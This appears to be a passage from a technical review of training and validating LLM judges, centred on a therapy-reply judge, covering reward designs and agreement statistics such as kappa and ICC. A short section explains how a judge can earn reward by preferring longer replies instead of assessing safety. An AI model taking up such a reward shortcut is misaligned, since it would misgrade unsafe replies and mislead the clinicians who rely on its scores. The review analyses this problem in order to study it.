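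The training set held about 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to logic and maths problems. The labels came from the known answers to those problems, so no expert had to rate anything. Xu and colleagues started from CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, and compared several ways of training it. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right answer in both orders:

| Training | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
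|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 37.7% |
| SFT | 42.9% | 33.0% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 38.8% |
| GRPO, better answer first in half the pairs | 52.0% | 41.3% |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples, twice the training time | 51.7% | 42.0% |
| J4R | 56.9% | 45.0% |

The comparison with SFT and DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because those two judges learned from critiques written by Llama-3.1-70B, while the GRPO judges learned from their own samples. The comparison with ordinary GRPO avoids this problem. J4R also gave the same verdict in both response orders on 81% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 73% for GRPO with balanced orders. Both parts of the advantage are necessary, since a judge trained on the pooled part alone did no better on JudgeBench than the untrained one.

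Across three benchmarks, J4R averaged 50.4%, compared with 47.2% for GPT-4o and 51.8% for the best judge with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 reached 68.4% without being trained as a judge. JudgeLRM-7B averaged 25.7%, although it often failed to produce the required output format.

Training on problems with checkable answers reduced accuracy on a benchmark of helpful, honest and harmless replies from 83.3% to 77.8%. Training a therapy judge on cheap labels from another field could likewise make it less accurate on therapy.

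TheraJudge scores one reply at a time, so it doesn't need to correct for answer order. The same idea could still apply to other changes that should not affect a score, such as reordering the dimensions in the prompt. The developer would pool verdicts sampled under several orderings.

### Assembled arguments and fresh samples

*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares training a judge offline, on examples assembled beforehand, with training it online, on its current samples. Both versions began with SFT on 707 difficult comparisons, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

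The offline version uses a second model, a critic, that is told to argue for the verdict the judge didn't choose. The judge's response and the critic's argument form a pair, and the one that defends the correct verdict is the better example. Training then combines DPO on these pairs with SFT on the better examples.

The online version uses GRPO. A correct choice adds 1 to the reward, and a format error subtracts 0.5. A third term depends on the judge's strength rating, which is how much better the winner is on a scale from 1 to 3. The paper prints this term as the distance between the judge's strength and the label's, without a minus sign. With a weight of 0.2, a judge that picks the right answer but gives strength 1 when the label is 3 would receive 1.4, while an exact match would receive 1. As printed, the formula fails the test for the same basic reason as TheraJudge's, although here a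 missing minus sign is the obvious explanation.

Huang and colleagues trained both versions on human preferences from HelpSteer2, a general dataset, and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| SFT on the 707 examples only | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| SFT on verdicts without reasoning | 54.6% | 83.5% |
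| Reward model (Bradley–Terry) | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Think-J, offline | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| Think-J, online | 84.1% | 85.3% |

The online version of Think-J did best on both models, but it beat the best simpler method by only 0.2 points on Llama and 1.8 on Qwen. The offline version narrowly lost to a simpler method on each. Think-J was more consistent than the simpler methods, each of which did well on one model and badly on the other. A 32-billion-parameter version trained on about 9,800 examples reached 90.5%, compared with 86.5% for the untrained model and 86.7% for GPT-4o.

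The paper also reports that PPO did much worse than GRPO. For Qwen, however, the PPO row matches the row for SFT with reasoning in every column, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The rewards in JudgeLRM, J4R and Think-J depend on the verdict and its format, not on whether the judge's argument for it is sound. Suppose an expert prefers reply B because reply A tells the person to stop taking their medication. A judge that picks B because it is longer receives the same reward as one that picks B because A's advice is dangerous.

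If a judge prefers a reply because it is longer, other training examples correct this only when the longer reply is the worse one. If the longer reply wins 80% of the training pairs, judging by length gets an average reward of 0.8. A judge that is still learning to assess safety, and is right 70% of the time, gets 0.7. Training would therefore favour judging by length, and the judge would fail when the longer reply is less safe.

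Separate scores for each dimension give the judge much more information about what the expert objected to than a single preference does. A 1 for Safety and a 5 for Empathy, for example, show that the expert objected to the response's safety, but not which sentence was unsafe.

Another approach is to reward intermediate steps. In *JudgePanel*, a single model writes a discussion among several imagined evaluators, who each give a verdict, respond to one another and may revise their views before a final verdict. One reward depends on whether a mistake first appeared in the initial verdicts, the discussion or the final decision. A second is higher for changes of mind that lead to the correct outcome. A third penalizes discussion that adds nothing, most heavily when it turns a correct majority into a wrong final verdict.

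The resulting 14-billion-parameter judge scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, while the best of twelve other models scored 67.1%. Its training also included supervised fine-tuning on about 8,500 discussions, so the result can't be attributed to the rewards alone. The rewards depend mainly on the verdicts at each stage, so an imagined evaluator who reaches the right verdict by a bad argument still counts as correct.

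### Learning from written reasons

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, from September 2026, describes a way to learn from the explanations that annotators write for their choices. It needs no separate teacher, because the same model plays both parts. As the student, it sees a request and two answers and writes a judgment. As the teacher, it also sees the annotator's explanation, which is one or two sentences long. At every token of the student's judgment, training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by minimizing

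L = (1/T) Σₜ KL( π(· | cₜ) ‖ π(· | cₜ, z) ).

T is the number of tokens, cₜ is the student's input and its output up to token t, and z is the explanation. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The teacher's probabilities stay fixed during each update, so only the student changes. The formula contains no reward. The annotator's opinion affects training by changing the teacher's next-token probabilities, and the finished judge works without being given an explanation.

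In one example, the annotator had called an answer "difficult to read". The student spread its probability across several criteria for the next word, while the teacher gave almost all of its probability to readability. In another, the student gave 83% probability to judging a story by its originality. The annotator's explanation stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher's probability shifted toward words such as "correctness" and "fidelity".

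The explanations have the most effect on these choices of criterion. In 102 judgments, the words naming a criterion made up 0.4% of the tokens but accounted for 11.1% of the total difference between student and teacher. Passages that named or defined criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens and accounted for 44.4% of the difference.

The researchers found that learning from only some tokens worked better than learning from all of them. They measured how much the explanation reduced the teacher's uncertainty at each token, and ignored the 70% of tokens with the largest reductions. They suggest that a very certain teacher encourages the student to memorize one phrase, while a less certain one keeps several suitable criteria available.

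They trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, a general preference dataset with written explanations, and compared the method with Dr. GRPO using a verdict reward. The table gives accuracy for the larger model, which has 30 billion parameters:

| Test | Dr. GRPO | Self-distillation, all tokens | Self-distillation, selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Factuality (RewardBench v2) | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
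| Focus (RewardBench v2) | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Maths (RewardBench v2) | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Safety (RewardBench v2) | 92.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

The explanations helped most where the judge must decide what matters in an answer. They did not help in maths, where the criterion is obvious and applying it is the hard part. The Safety result would worry a developer of a therapy judge, but it is not consistent. The larger model's Safety accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.8% on RM-Bench, and the 4-billion-parameter model's rose from 83.8% to 89.1% on RewardBench v2. Selecting tokens also mattered, since the larger model's average was no better than with Dr. GRPO when all tokens were used.

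The team then used each judge to choose the best of eight pieces of creative writing in a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each winner with a reference text. The self-distilled judge's winners beat the reference 63.2% of the time, and the Dr. GRPO judge's winners beat it 55.6% of the time.

This approach seems promising for therapy, where much of the expertise lies in knowing what to look for. An explanation such as "names the feeling but offers no next step" would direct a judge toward Guidance. According to the study, the method depends on explanations that identify a deciding criterion, so a generic remark such as "good reply" would not help. Writing even one useful sentence per reply would also noticeably increase the time experts spend on ratings.

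### Who sets the weights

Training a judge on seven dimensions requires combining seven errors into one reward. The ratings don't determine how to weight those errors. An expert who gives a reply 2 for Guidance and 4 for Safety hasn't said how many points of Guidance are worth one point of Safety. Developers therefore choose the weights, with or without input from clinicians. TheraJudge gives Empathy the largest weight, 0.25, and Safety the second largest, 0.20. Its four cognitive dimensions have the same total weight as its three affective ones.

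When the reward contains the expert's scores, as in the repaired formula above, the best verdict is an exact match with those scores, whatever the weights, as long as they are all positive. The weights matter when the judge has to choose between imperfect verdicts. Suppose one verdict misses Guidance by two points and loses 0.20, and another misses Empathy by one point and loses 0.25. The first gets the higher reward. If these two are the whole group, the update also makes the first verdict's wrong Guidance score more likely, because all its tokens share one advantage. These effects should average out over many samples, but they make learning noisier for dimensions with small weights. A developer could avoid most of the problem by giving each score its own advantage, based only on the error in that dimension.

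A dimension's influence also depends on how much its errors vary. If Safety errors typically vary by 0.2 points within a group and Empathy errors by 0.8, the weighted variation is 0.04 for Safety and 0.20 for Empathy, so Empathy has five times the influence although its weight is only slightly larger. Normalizing each dimension's errors separately before adding them, as *JudgePanel* does with its rewards, would bring each dimension's influence back in line with its weight.

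Poorly chosen reward weights can leave a judge less accurate than it was before training. When Huang and colleagues raised the weight of the strength term from 0.2 to 0.5, their 32-billion-parameter judge fell from 90.5% to 74.8% on RewardBench, below the untrained model's 86.5%. Dropping the format term reduced the score to 79.4%. The best setting also depended on the model, since the 7-billion-parameter judge did better without the strength term.

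*JudgePanel* adjusts its weights during training. Each reward has a target, and the basic update is

new weight = old weight × (1 + α × (target − current average reward)).

The constant α is larger when a reward is below its target than when it is above, so weights rise faster than they fall. Limits and smoothing prevent sudden swings. This rule suits rewards that improve at different speeds. The format reward, for example, levelled off after about 50 steps while the others were still improving. Someone would still have to choose the targets, but a therapy judge could use the same rule to put more weight on Safety while its Safety scores lag behind the experts'.

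The weights have a more direct effect if a clinic or developer later adds up the seven scores to rank replies. With TheraJudge's weights, a reply that scores 1 for Safety and 5 for everything else totals 4.2, the same as a reply that scores 5 for Safety and 4 for everything else. Few clinicians would consider them equally good. Developers could ask clinicians to choose between whole replies and then estimate the weights that best predict their choices. But even after a modest change in the weights, high scores elsewhere could still make up for an unsafe reply, so a minimum Safety score is probably the better safeguard.

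## How agreement with experts is measured

Researchers test a trained judge by comparing its scores with experts' scores on replies not used in its training. They use several statistics, and the same judge can score well on one and poorly on another. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies of judges in medicine and health. Among the studies that reported each statistic, the median was 83% for percentage agreement with experts, 0.78 for Cohen's kappa and 0.69 for correlation. These statistics measure different things, so a correlation of 0.69 is not necessarily worse than 83% agreement.

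### Agreement on single scores

Percentage agreement is the share of replies to which the judge and the expert give the same score. In the therapy exchange quoted earlier, GPT-4o matched the expert on three of the seven dimensions, or 43%. Its three-point miss on Guidance counts the same as its one-point miss on Empathy. A judge can also get high agreement by guessing the most common score. If the experts gave Safety a 5 on 90% of replies, a judge that always answered 5 without reading them would agree with the experts 90% of the time.

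Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave each score as often as before but assigned the scores to items at random. For the judge that always answers 5, both are 0.9, so kappa is zero. In one study in the healthcare review, a judge agreed with experts 80% of the time but had a kappa of 0.59, which implies that about 51% agreement was expected by chance.

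Weighted kappa also takes account of how far apart the scores are:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij o_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij).

Here, o_ij is the share of replies that the judge scores i and the expert scores j, and e_ij is the share expected by chance. The penalty w_ij is usually |i − j| or (i − j)². If the expert gave a reply a 1, the squared penalty is sixteen times as large when the judge gives it a 5 as when the judge gives it a 2.

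Mean squared error is the average of (y − y*)² over all replies, where y is the judge's score and y* is the expert's. Its square root is in points on the rating scale, and for TheraJudge it was 0.82. The corresponding mean squared error of 0.67 could mean that two thirds of the scores are off by one point and the rest are exact, or that one in six is off by two points and the rest are exact.

Mean squared error combines a judge's general leniency with its other mistakes:

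mean squared error = bias² + variance of the errors.

The bias is the judge's average score minus the expert's. Badawi and colleagues tested four general models as judges. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a mean squared error of 1.18 on Empathy and a bias of +0.64, which means it scored more leniently than the expert. Leniency accounts for the square of the bias, 0.41, or about a third of the mean squared error. Subtracting 0.64 from every score would lower the root-mean-square error from 1.09 points to 0.88.

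A low error can also be uninformative. On Safety, Claude's typical error was 0.72 points, but a judge that gave every reply a 5 would have had a typical error of 0.77, because the experts' scores averaged 4.73 and most were at or near the top.

### Order and level

An intraclass correlation (ICC) compares how much the rated items differ with how much the raters disagree. Badawi and colleagues use two versions, ICC(C,1) for consistency and ICC(A,1) for absolute agreement. If one rater scores every item higher than another by the same amount, ICC(A,1) falls but ICC(C,1) does not change.

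Both start from a table with one row for each of n systems and one column for each of k raters. Here a system is a source of replies, such as GPT-4o, and there are two raters, the experts and the judge. Three quantities summarize the table:

- M_S measures how much the systems differ. It is k/(n − 1) times the sum of squared differences between each system's mean and the overall mean.
- M_R measures how much the raters differ in level. It is n/(k − 1) times the sum of squared differences between each rater's mean and the overall mean.
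- M_E measures the remaining disagreement. Take each score, subtract its system's mean and its rater's mean, and add the overall mean. M_E is the sum of the squares of these remainders, divided by (n − 1)(k − 1).

The two coefficients are

ICC(C,1) = (M_S − M_E) / (M_S + (k − 1)M_E)

ICC(A,1) = (M_S − M_E) / (M_S + (k − 1)M_E + k(M_R − M_E)/n).

The extra term in ICC(A,1) contains M_R, so it grows when one rater is more generous than the other. Badawi and colleagues illustrate this with five systems and a judge that scores each of them exactly 0.8 points too high:

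| System | Experts' average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemini | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek | 2.1 | 2.9 |

For these numbers, M_S is 1.214 and M_R is 1.6. M_E is zero because the difference is the same in every row. ICC(C,1) is therefore 1.214/1.214, or 1.00, and ICC(A,1) is 1.214/(1.214 + 2 × 1.6/5), or about 0.65. A developer might discard the judge because its mean squared error is 0.64, but subtracting 0.8 from its scores would make them match the expert scores exactly.

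Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both the consistency ICC, ICC(C,1), and the absolute-agreement ICC, ICC(A,1), because a higher consistency ICC indicates bias. On Guidance, GPT-4o had an ICC(C,1) of 0.85 but an ICC(A,1) of 0.48, and it scored replies 0.77 points higher than the experts on average.

With two raters, the consistency formula reduces to

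ICC(C,1) = 1 − V_d / (V_h + V_j).

V_h is the variance of the experts' averages across systems, V_j is the variance of the judge's, and V_d is the variance of the differences between them. This form shows that ICC(C,1) depends on the spread of the scores as well as their order, although Badawi and colleagues describe it as rank agreement. If a judge puts the systems in perfect order but spreads its scores over half the experts' range, V_j and V_d are each a quarter of V_h, and ICC(C,1) is 0.80.

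Pearson correlation is the easiest of these tests to pass because it ignores whether a judge's scores are consistently higher or lower than people's, and whether they are more or less spread out. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of the 54 judges tested reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings. Only 27 of those also passed a second test, which used kappa to check whether a judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

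Mean squared error and M_E are easy to confuse because statisticians abbreviate both as MSE. Badawi and colleagues argue in an appendix that mean squared error hides unreliable judgments, and they cite a reassuringly low value of 0.021 for Claude on Empathy. That value is actually M_E, a component of the ICC. The mean squared error was the 1.18 given above, which is too high to suggest good agreement.

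### System averages and single answers

For TheraJudge, Badawi and colleagues average each system's scores over all conversations before calculating the ICC, so each coefficient compares nine pairs of averages. This choice matters more than any other for interpreting the results. To prevent bias towards related models, the team left out one system for each judge, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was judging.

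Rahman and colleagues adopted this method for TheraJudge, and their results table specifies nine models per judge. TheraJudge's average ICC(C,1) of 0.949 is almost certainly system-level agreement, that is, how well the judge compares sources of responses. The paper's description of the ICC as showing whether a judge preserves the order of responses within each comparison group sounds like a claim about single responses.

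Averaging removes much of a judge's error. The test set has 2,000 replies from ten sources, or about 200 per source. If TheraJudge's errors are unbiased and independent, a typical error of 0.82 on one answer becomes

0.82 / √200 ≈ 0.06

on the average of 200. The best and worst models in the experts' ratings are 1.44 points apart on Guidance, so an error of 0.06 would hardly disturb their order. A judge could therefore rank the systems almost perfectly and still often misgrade a single reply by a point or more.

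Real errors shrink less than this, because judges repeat some of them across a system's replies. Claude's errors on single Empathy scores had a standard deviation of 0.88 after its general leniency was subtracted. If those errors had been independent, averaging over the roughly 990 replies from each system would have reduced this to about 0.03. The published M_E implies that the differences between Claude's system averages and the experts' had a standard deviation of about 0.2, seven times as much. Claude evidently overrated some systems' empathy and underrated others', and more replies would not have corrected that.

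Badawi and colleagues published ICCs only for system averages, but they also reported the errors and variances of the single scores. Putting those into the two-rater formula gives an answer-level ICC(C,1). For Claude, the two compare as follows:

| Dimension | ICC(C,1), system averages | ICC(C,1), single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Informativeness | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Relevance | 0.73 | 0.33 |
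| Safety | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Empathy | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Understanding | 0.79 | 0.33 |

Badawi and colleagues classify an ICC below 0.50 as poor, 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 as good and anything higher as excellent. By these thresholds, Claude's agreement with experts on Empathy is excellent for comparing systems but poor for grading single replies. Not all of this difference is due to the judge, because an expert's scores also contain noise that averaging removes.

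*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a similar difference outside therapy. People and judges rated 300 samples of behaviour from 25 language models. For guardedness, their ratings had a correlation of 0.60 on single samples and 0.78 on the models' averages. For deference, the correlation on single samples was only 0.14, and agreement remained poor after averaging.

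Good system rankings are not guaranteed either. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous systems. They measured agreement with the votes by kappa, and agreement between the resulting rankings of nine systems by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

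| Judge | Kappa on single verdicts | Kendall's τ on nine systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reasoning turned off | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku ranked the systems much as the voters did, despite a kappa of 0.30 or less. Noise in the votes probably explains part of the low kappa, since only one user voted on each pair. Opus and Sonnet made errors that averaging could not remove. For example, both placed Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine systems, while the voters placed it seventh.

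Han and Kim also examined how many verdicts a judge needs before it reliably picks the same winner as the voters. Of the 23 pairs of systems that the voters separated most clearly, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' winner for 22 with only 25 verdicts per pair. Opus did not reliably pick the voters' winner for 8 of the 23 at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. For those 8 pairs, a better judge would help more than additional verdicts.

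The level of agreement that matters depends on how the scores are used. A clinic choosing between two chatbots needs reliable average scores for each, while one that screens replies before sending them needs accurate scores for individual replies. Rahman and colleagues also need accurate individual scores, because they use TheraJudge's scores to decide which parts of a reply other models should rewrite.

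Replies to be screened or rewritten also tend to come from one model, which makes them harder to tell apart. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave judges two sets of answers to the same 650 questions, one from six models of very different ability and one entirely from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges were about 200% more inconsistent on the single-model answers. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed to keep a stable preference in nearly a quarter of these difficult cases. Comparisons between nine systems, some much weaker than others, are closer to the easier six-model set.

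### When the systems score alike

An ICC also depends on how much the systems differ. In the formula 1 − V_d/(V_h + V_j), the judge's errors affect V_d, but the same V_d lowers the result more when the systems' averages are close together. Statisticians call this problem restricted range. It affects the therapy dimensions very unequally:

| Dimension | Lowest model average | Highest model average | Gap | Human replies (implied) |
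|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.07 | 4.51 | 1.44 | 2.1 |
| Helpfulness | 3.20 | 4.72 | 1.52 | 2.6 |
| Relevance | 4.08 | 4.89 | 0.81 | 3.9 |
| Safety | 4.46 | 4.96 | 0.50 | 4.4 |

These are the experts' scores. The last column follows from the overall averages that Badawi and colleagues report for each judge. Those averages add up only if the nine "models" in each ICC are eight language models and the human replies. The human replies scored far below every model on Guidance and Helpfulness but only slightly below the weakest model on Safety. Including them therefore makes it much easier to judge Guidance and Helpfulness consistently, but only slightly easier for Safety.

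If a judge's averages varied as much as the experts' across the nine language models, and its differences from the experts' averages had a standard deviation of 0.17 on every dimension, its ICC(C,1) would be 0.93 for Guidance and 0.56 for Safety, even though it was equally accurate on both.

Leaving aside its general leniency, GPT-4o was more accurate on Safety than on Guidance. Its system averages differed from the experts' by about 0.18 points on Safety and 0.33 on Guidance. Yet its ICC(C,1) was 0.48 for Safety and 0.85 for Guidance. A constant bias also lowers ICC(A,1) more when the systems' averages span a narrow range. In the five-system example, the same 0.8-point shift would lower ICC(A,1) to 0.32 if the averages were half as far apart.

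Badawi and colleagues suggest that general models may lack the expertise to judge safety. The low Safety ICCs show that the judges could not reliably tell which system was safer, but this was hard because three of the systems averaged 4.95 or 4.96. The coefficients are weak evidence of whether a judge would notice a dangerous reply. Ordinary error is also a poor guide, since it is low even for a judge that always answers 5. A clinic would learn more from what share of the replies that experts scored 1 or 2 also got a 1 or 2 from the judge. Li and colleagues similarly stress missed unsafe outputs in their advice on clinical use.

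### Intervals from nine systems

Each ICC is calculated from nine systems, and a different selection of systems could have given a quite different value. Badawi and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw nine systems at random from the original nine, allowing repeats, and recalculate the ICC. They do this 1,000 times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

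A typical draw contains only about six different systems, so the results vary widely. GPT-4o's ICC(C,1) of 0.48 for Safety has an interval of 0.12 to 0.86, from almost no agreement to good agreement. Narrowing this interval would require more systems, because scoring more conversations would make each average more precise but have little effect on the interval.

One unusual system can have a large effect on the ICC. Claude's ICC(C,1) for Empathy is 0.91, but its interval runs from 0.43 to 0.96, much further below the estimate than above it. This is probably because of the human replies, which averaged about 2.8 for Empathy, while the weakest language model averaged 3.62. About 35% of draws leave out the human replies, and the ICC falls in those draws because the remaining systems are much closer together.

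Badawi and colleagues also grade reliability by the width of the interval, with cut-offs based on the widths in their own study. The interval can be narrow even when the ICC is mediocre. Rahman and colleagues use similar labels and call the SFT judge's Safety result "Excellent" because its interval is narrow, even though the ICC is only 0.605. Their printed widths also need checking, since the table gives 0.901 for TheraJudge's Safety interval, which runs from 0.561 to 0.958 and is therefore 0.397 wide.

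Rankings are also uncertain when they cover few systems. In Han and Kim's study, a τ of 0.89 differs from one of 0.67 by the order of only four pairs of systems out of 36. All five judges' rankings were also compatible with random disagreement, so the rankings alone could not show whether any judge had systematic preferences. A separate comparison of how each judge scored each company's models did reveal systematic preferences.

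### Agreement with whom

Each of these statistics also depends on whose ratings serve as the reference. The healthcare review describes a case from *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) in which the same judge reached an agreement of 0.83 when it only had to match at least one expert, and 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

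Counting a judge as correct when it matches at least one expert is a lenient test, and it becomes more lenient as the experts disagree more. If three experts split two to one on whether a summary is acceptable, either verdict counts as correct. Requiring the judge to match the majority is stricter, but it counts the judge as wrong for agreeing with a qualified expert in the minority.

Measured agreement also depends on who the raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared a judge's scores with those of experts and crowdworkers who had rated the same collection of summaries. The judge had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, and making it 64 times larger did not close the gap. A weak judge is unlikely to explain the gap, because a panel of three experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better. The experts' scores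 differed between the systems that wrote the summaries, while the crowdworkers' scores varied mainly with the article being summarized.

A judge's agreement with experts also needs a human baseline. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that many studies measure the judge's agreement with a pooled label, such as the median of several ratings, and then compare it with the agreement between individual people. This favours the judge, because pooling removes some of the noise that lowers agreement between individuals. It is fairer to compare the judge with individual raters, or to compare a person with the pooled ratings of the others. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a study of hospital discharge summaries, took the second approach. It measured the agreement of each of seven physicians with the majority of the other six, and used the average as its baseline for a single expert.

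## Which dimensions improved in the therapy judge

Rahman and colleagues tested TheraJudge on 2,000 replies not seen in training. They compared it with zero-shot and SFT versions of the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and with four closed models: GPT-4o from 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini from 2025. Newer models have since replaced all four, so outperforming them doesn't show that TheraJudge would outperform current models.

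It is unclear how many different messages the 2,000 replies answer. Badawi and colleagues had experts rate ten replies to each of 1,000 messages. If those are the data, the judge trained on 800 messages and was tested on 200. Rahman and colleagues mention 10,000 conversations. If those are all different messages, most of the ratings must have come from a source that neither team describes. In the companion study, Badawi and colleagues had experts rate 500 conversations, which may or may not be among the 1,000.

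The smaller number is more likely, and it would make the test weaker than it sounds. Ten replies to one message share whatever makes that message easy or hard to judge, so 200 messages with ten replies each provide less information than 2,000 separate messages.

### Agreement on each dimension

The table gives ICC(C,1), which here measures how consistently the judge and the experts score nine systems relative to one another:

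| Dimension | Zero-shot | SFT | TheraJudge (GRPO) | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.650 | 0.929 | 0.989 | 0.948 (o4-mini) |
| Informativeness | 0.802 | 0.895 | 0.983 | 0.918 (o4-mini) |
| Relevance | 0.519 | 0.760 | 0.960 | 0.730 (Claude) |
| Safety | 0.145 | 0.605 | 0.879 | 0.685 (Claude) |
| Empathy | 0.616 | 0.874 | 0.932 | 0.906 (Claude) |
| Helpfulness | 0.761 | 0.921 | 0.945 | 0.900 (Claude) |
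| Understanding | 0.870 | 0.803 | 0.960 | 0.871 (o4-mini) |
| Average | 0.623 | 0.827 | 0.949 | 0.830 (Claude) |

TheraJudge has the highest value on every dimension. SFT raised the average by 0.204, and GRPO added another 0.122. After SFT alone, the judge already matched Claude, the closed model with the highest average.

The comparison with the closed models is only approximate. Rahman and colleagues took those models' results from the earlier study, which used all 1,000 conversations rather than the held-out ones. The nine systems also differ slightly from judge to judge.

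TheraJudge's lead over the closed models is larger on ICC(A,1) than on ICC(C,1), because ICC(A,1) also requires scores to match the experts' in level. TheraJudge averages 0.933 on ICC(A,1), compared with 0.731 for Claude. On Empathy, its ICC(C,1) is only 0.026 higher than Claude's, but its ICC(A,1) is 0.919 compared with 0.474. Most of its advantage on Empathy therefore comes from scoring at the experts' level, and correcting Claude's scores for leniency would provide much of the same benefit.

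### Three rankings of the same gains

Rahman and colleagues write in their results that Relevance, Empathy and Understanding improved most over both the SFT judge and the zero-shot judge. Their own numbers don't support this for Empathy:

| Dimension | Gain over SFT | Gain over zero-shot | Share of SFT's remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +0.274 | +0.734 | 69% |
| Relevance | +0.200 | +0.441 | 83% |
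| Understanding | +0.157 | +0.090 | 80% |
| Informativeness | +0.088 | +0.181 | 84% |
| Guidance | +0.060 | +0.339 | 85% |
| Empathy | +0.058 | +0.316 | 46% |
| Helpfulness | +0.024 | +0.184 | 30% |

The gap in the last column is the distance between the SFT judge's ICC(C,1) and 1, which would be perfect consistency. If S is the SFT judge's value and G is TheraJudge's, the share closed is

(G − S) / (1 − S).

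For Guidance, this is 0.060/0.071, or 85%.

Safety improved most over both the SFT and zero-shot baselines. Of the seven dimensions, empathy had the sixth-largest gain over SFT and the fourth-largest over zero-shot. Understanding had the third-largest gain over SFT but the smallest over zero-shot, because the zero-shot judge was already good at it.

The rankings differ mainly because the dimensions started from different levels. A dimension's gain over SFT is the gap SFT left times the share of that gap GRPO closed. SFT left a gap of 0.395 on Safety and 0.071 on Guidance. GRPO closed a larger share of the Guidance gap, but Safety gained much more because its gap was more than five times as large.

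Each ranking is useful for a different decision. For a developer who already has expert ratings and an SFT judge, the gain over SFT shows what GRPO might add. For someone deciding whether to collect ratings at all, the gain over zero-shot is more useful because it includes the benefit of both SFT and GRPO. The share of the gap closed is better for comparing dimensions, because a dimension that starts at 0.929 cannot gain 0.274. It also partly corrects for restricted range, since the systems' true averages are equally close together before and after training. However, a small error in a high ICC can change the share a lot. If the SFT judge's Helpfulness ICC had been 0.901 rather than 0.921, the share would have been 44% instead of 30%.

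The appendix also gives the gains as percentages of the starting ICC, which exaggerates improvements from a low start. Safety's rise from 0.145 to 0.879, for example, is a gain of about 505%. Averaging the seven percentages gives the 107% improvement that Rahman and colleagues report, but without Safety the average would be about 41%. They also report a 52% rise in the average ICC, which is a fairer summary.

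The paper names different dimensions in different places. The abstract emphasizes Safety, Relevance and Empathy, while the appendix correctly lists Understanding, Safety and Relevance as the largest gains over SFT. The list in the results would be correct if it ranked dimensions by how much the lower ends of their confidence intervals rose over SFT, since the largest rises were for Relevance (0.264), Empathy (0.250) and Understanding (0.236). Rahman and colleagues don't say that they used this measure, so the match may be a coincidence.

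Safety has the lowest ICC but may not have the largest errors. The errors can be estimated in points from the experts' published averages for each system, if TheraJudge's averages vary about as much as the experts' do. Leaving aside any constant leniency, TheraJudge's system averages would differ from the experts' by about 0.11 points on both Safety and Guidance, even though Safety has an ICC(C,1) of 0.879 and Guidance one of 0.989. The largest errors would be on two of the three affective dimensions, Empathy (0.20) and Helpfulness (0.23).

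Extra weight in the reward does not seem to have helped. Empathy, Safety and Helpfulness have the three largest weights in the published formula, but GRPO closed the smallest shares of the gap on them. It closed 80% to 85% of the gap on the other four dimensions. Rahman and colleagues describe a version with equal weights, and its results by dimension would help show whether the weights had any effect.

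### The dip in Understanding

Understanding is the only dimension on which SFT made the model less consistent with the experts. The ICC(C,1) fell from 0.870 to 0.803 after SFT, then rose to 0.960 with TheraJudge, so about 43% of TheraJudge's gain over SFT recovers what SFT had lost.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that supervised learning alone may not capture the full complexity of human therapeutic judgment. That is possible, but the evidence for a real loss is weak. The zero-shot judge's interval (0.471 to 0.924) contains the SFT judge's (0.646 to 0.862), and SFT slightly raised ICC(A,1) on Understanding, from 0.712 to 0.743. The SFT judge was apparently closer to the experts' score level but less consistent about which systems understood the person better.

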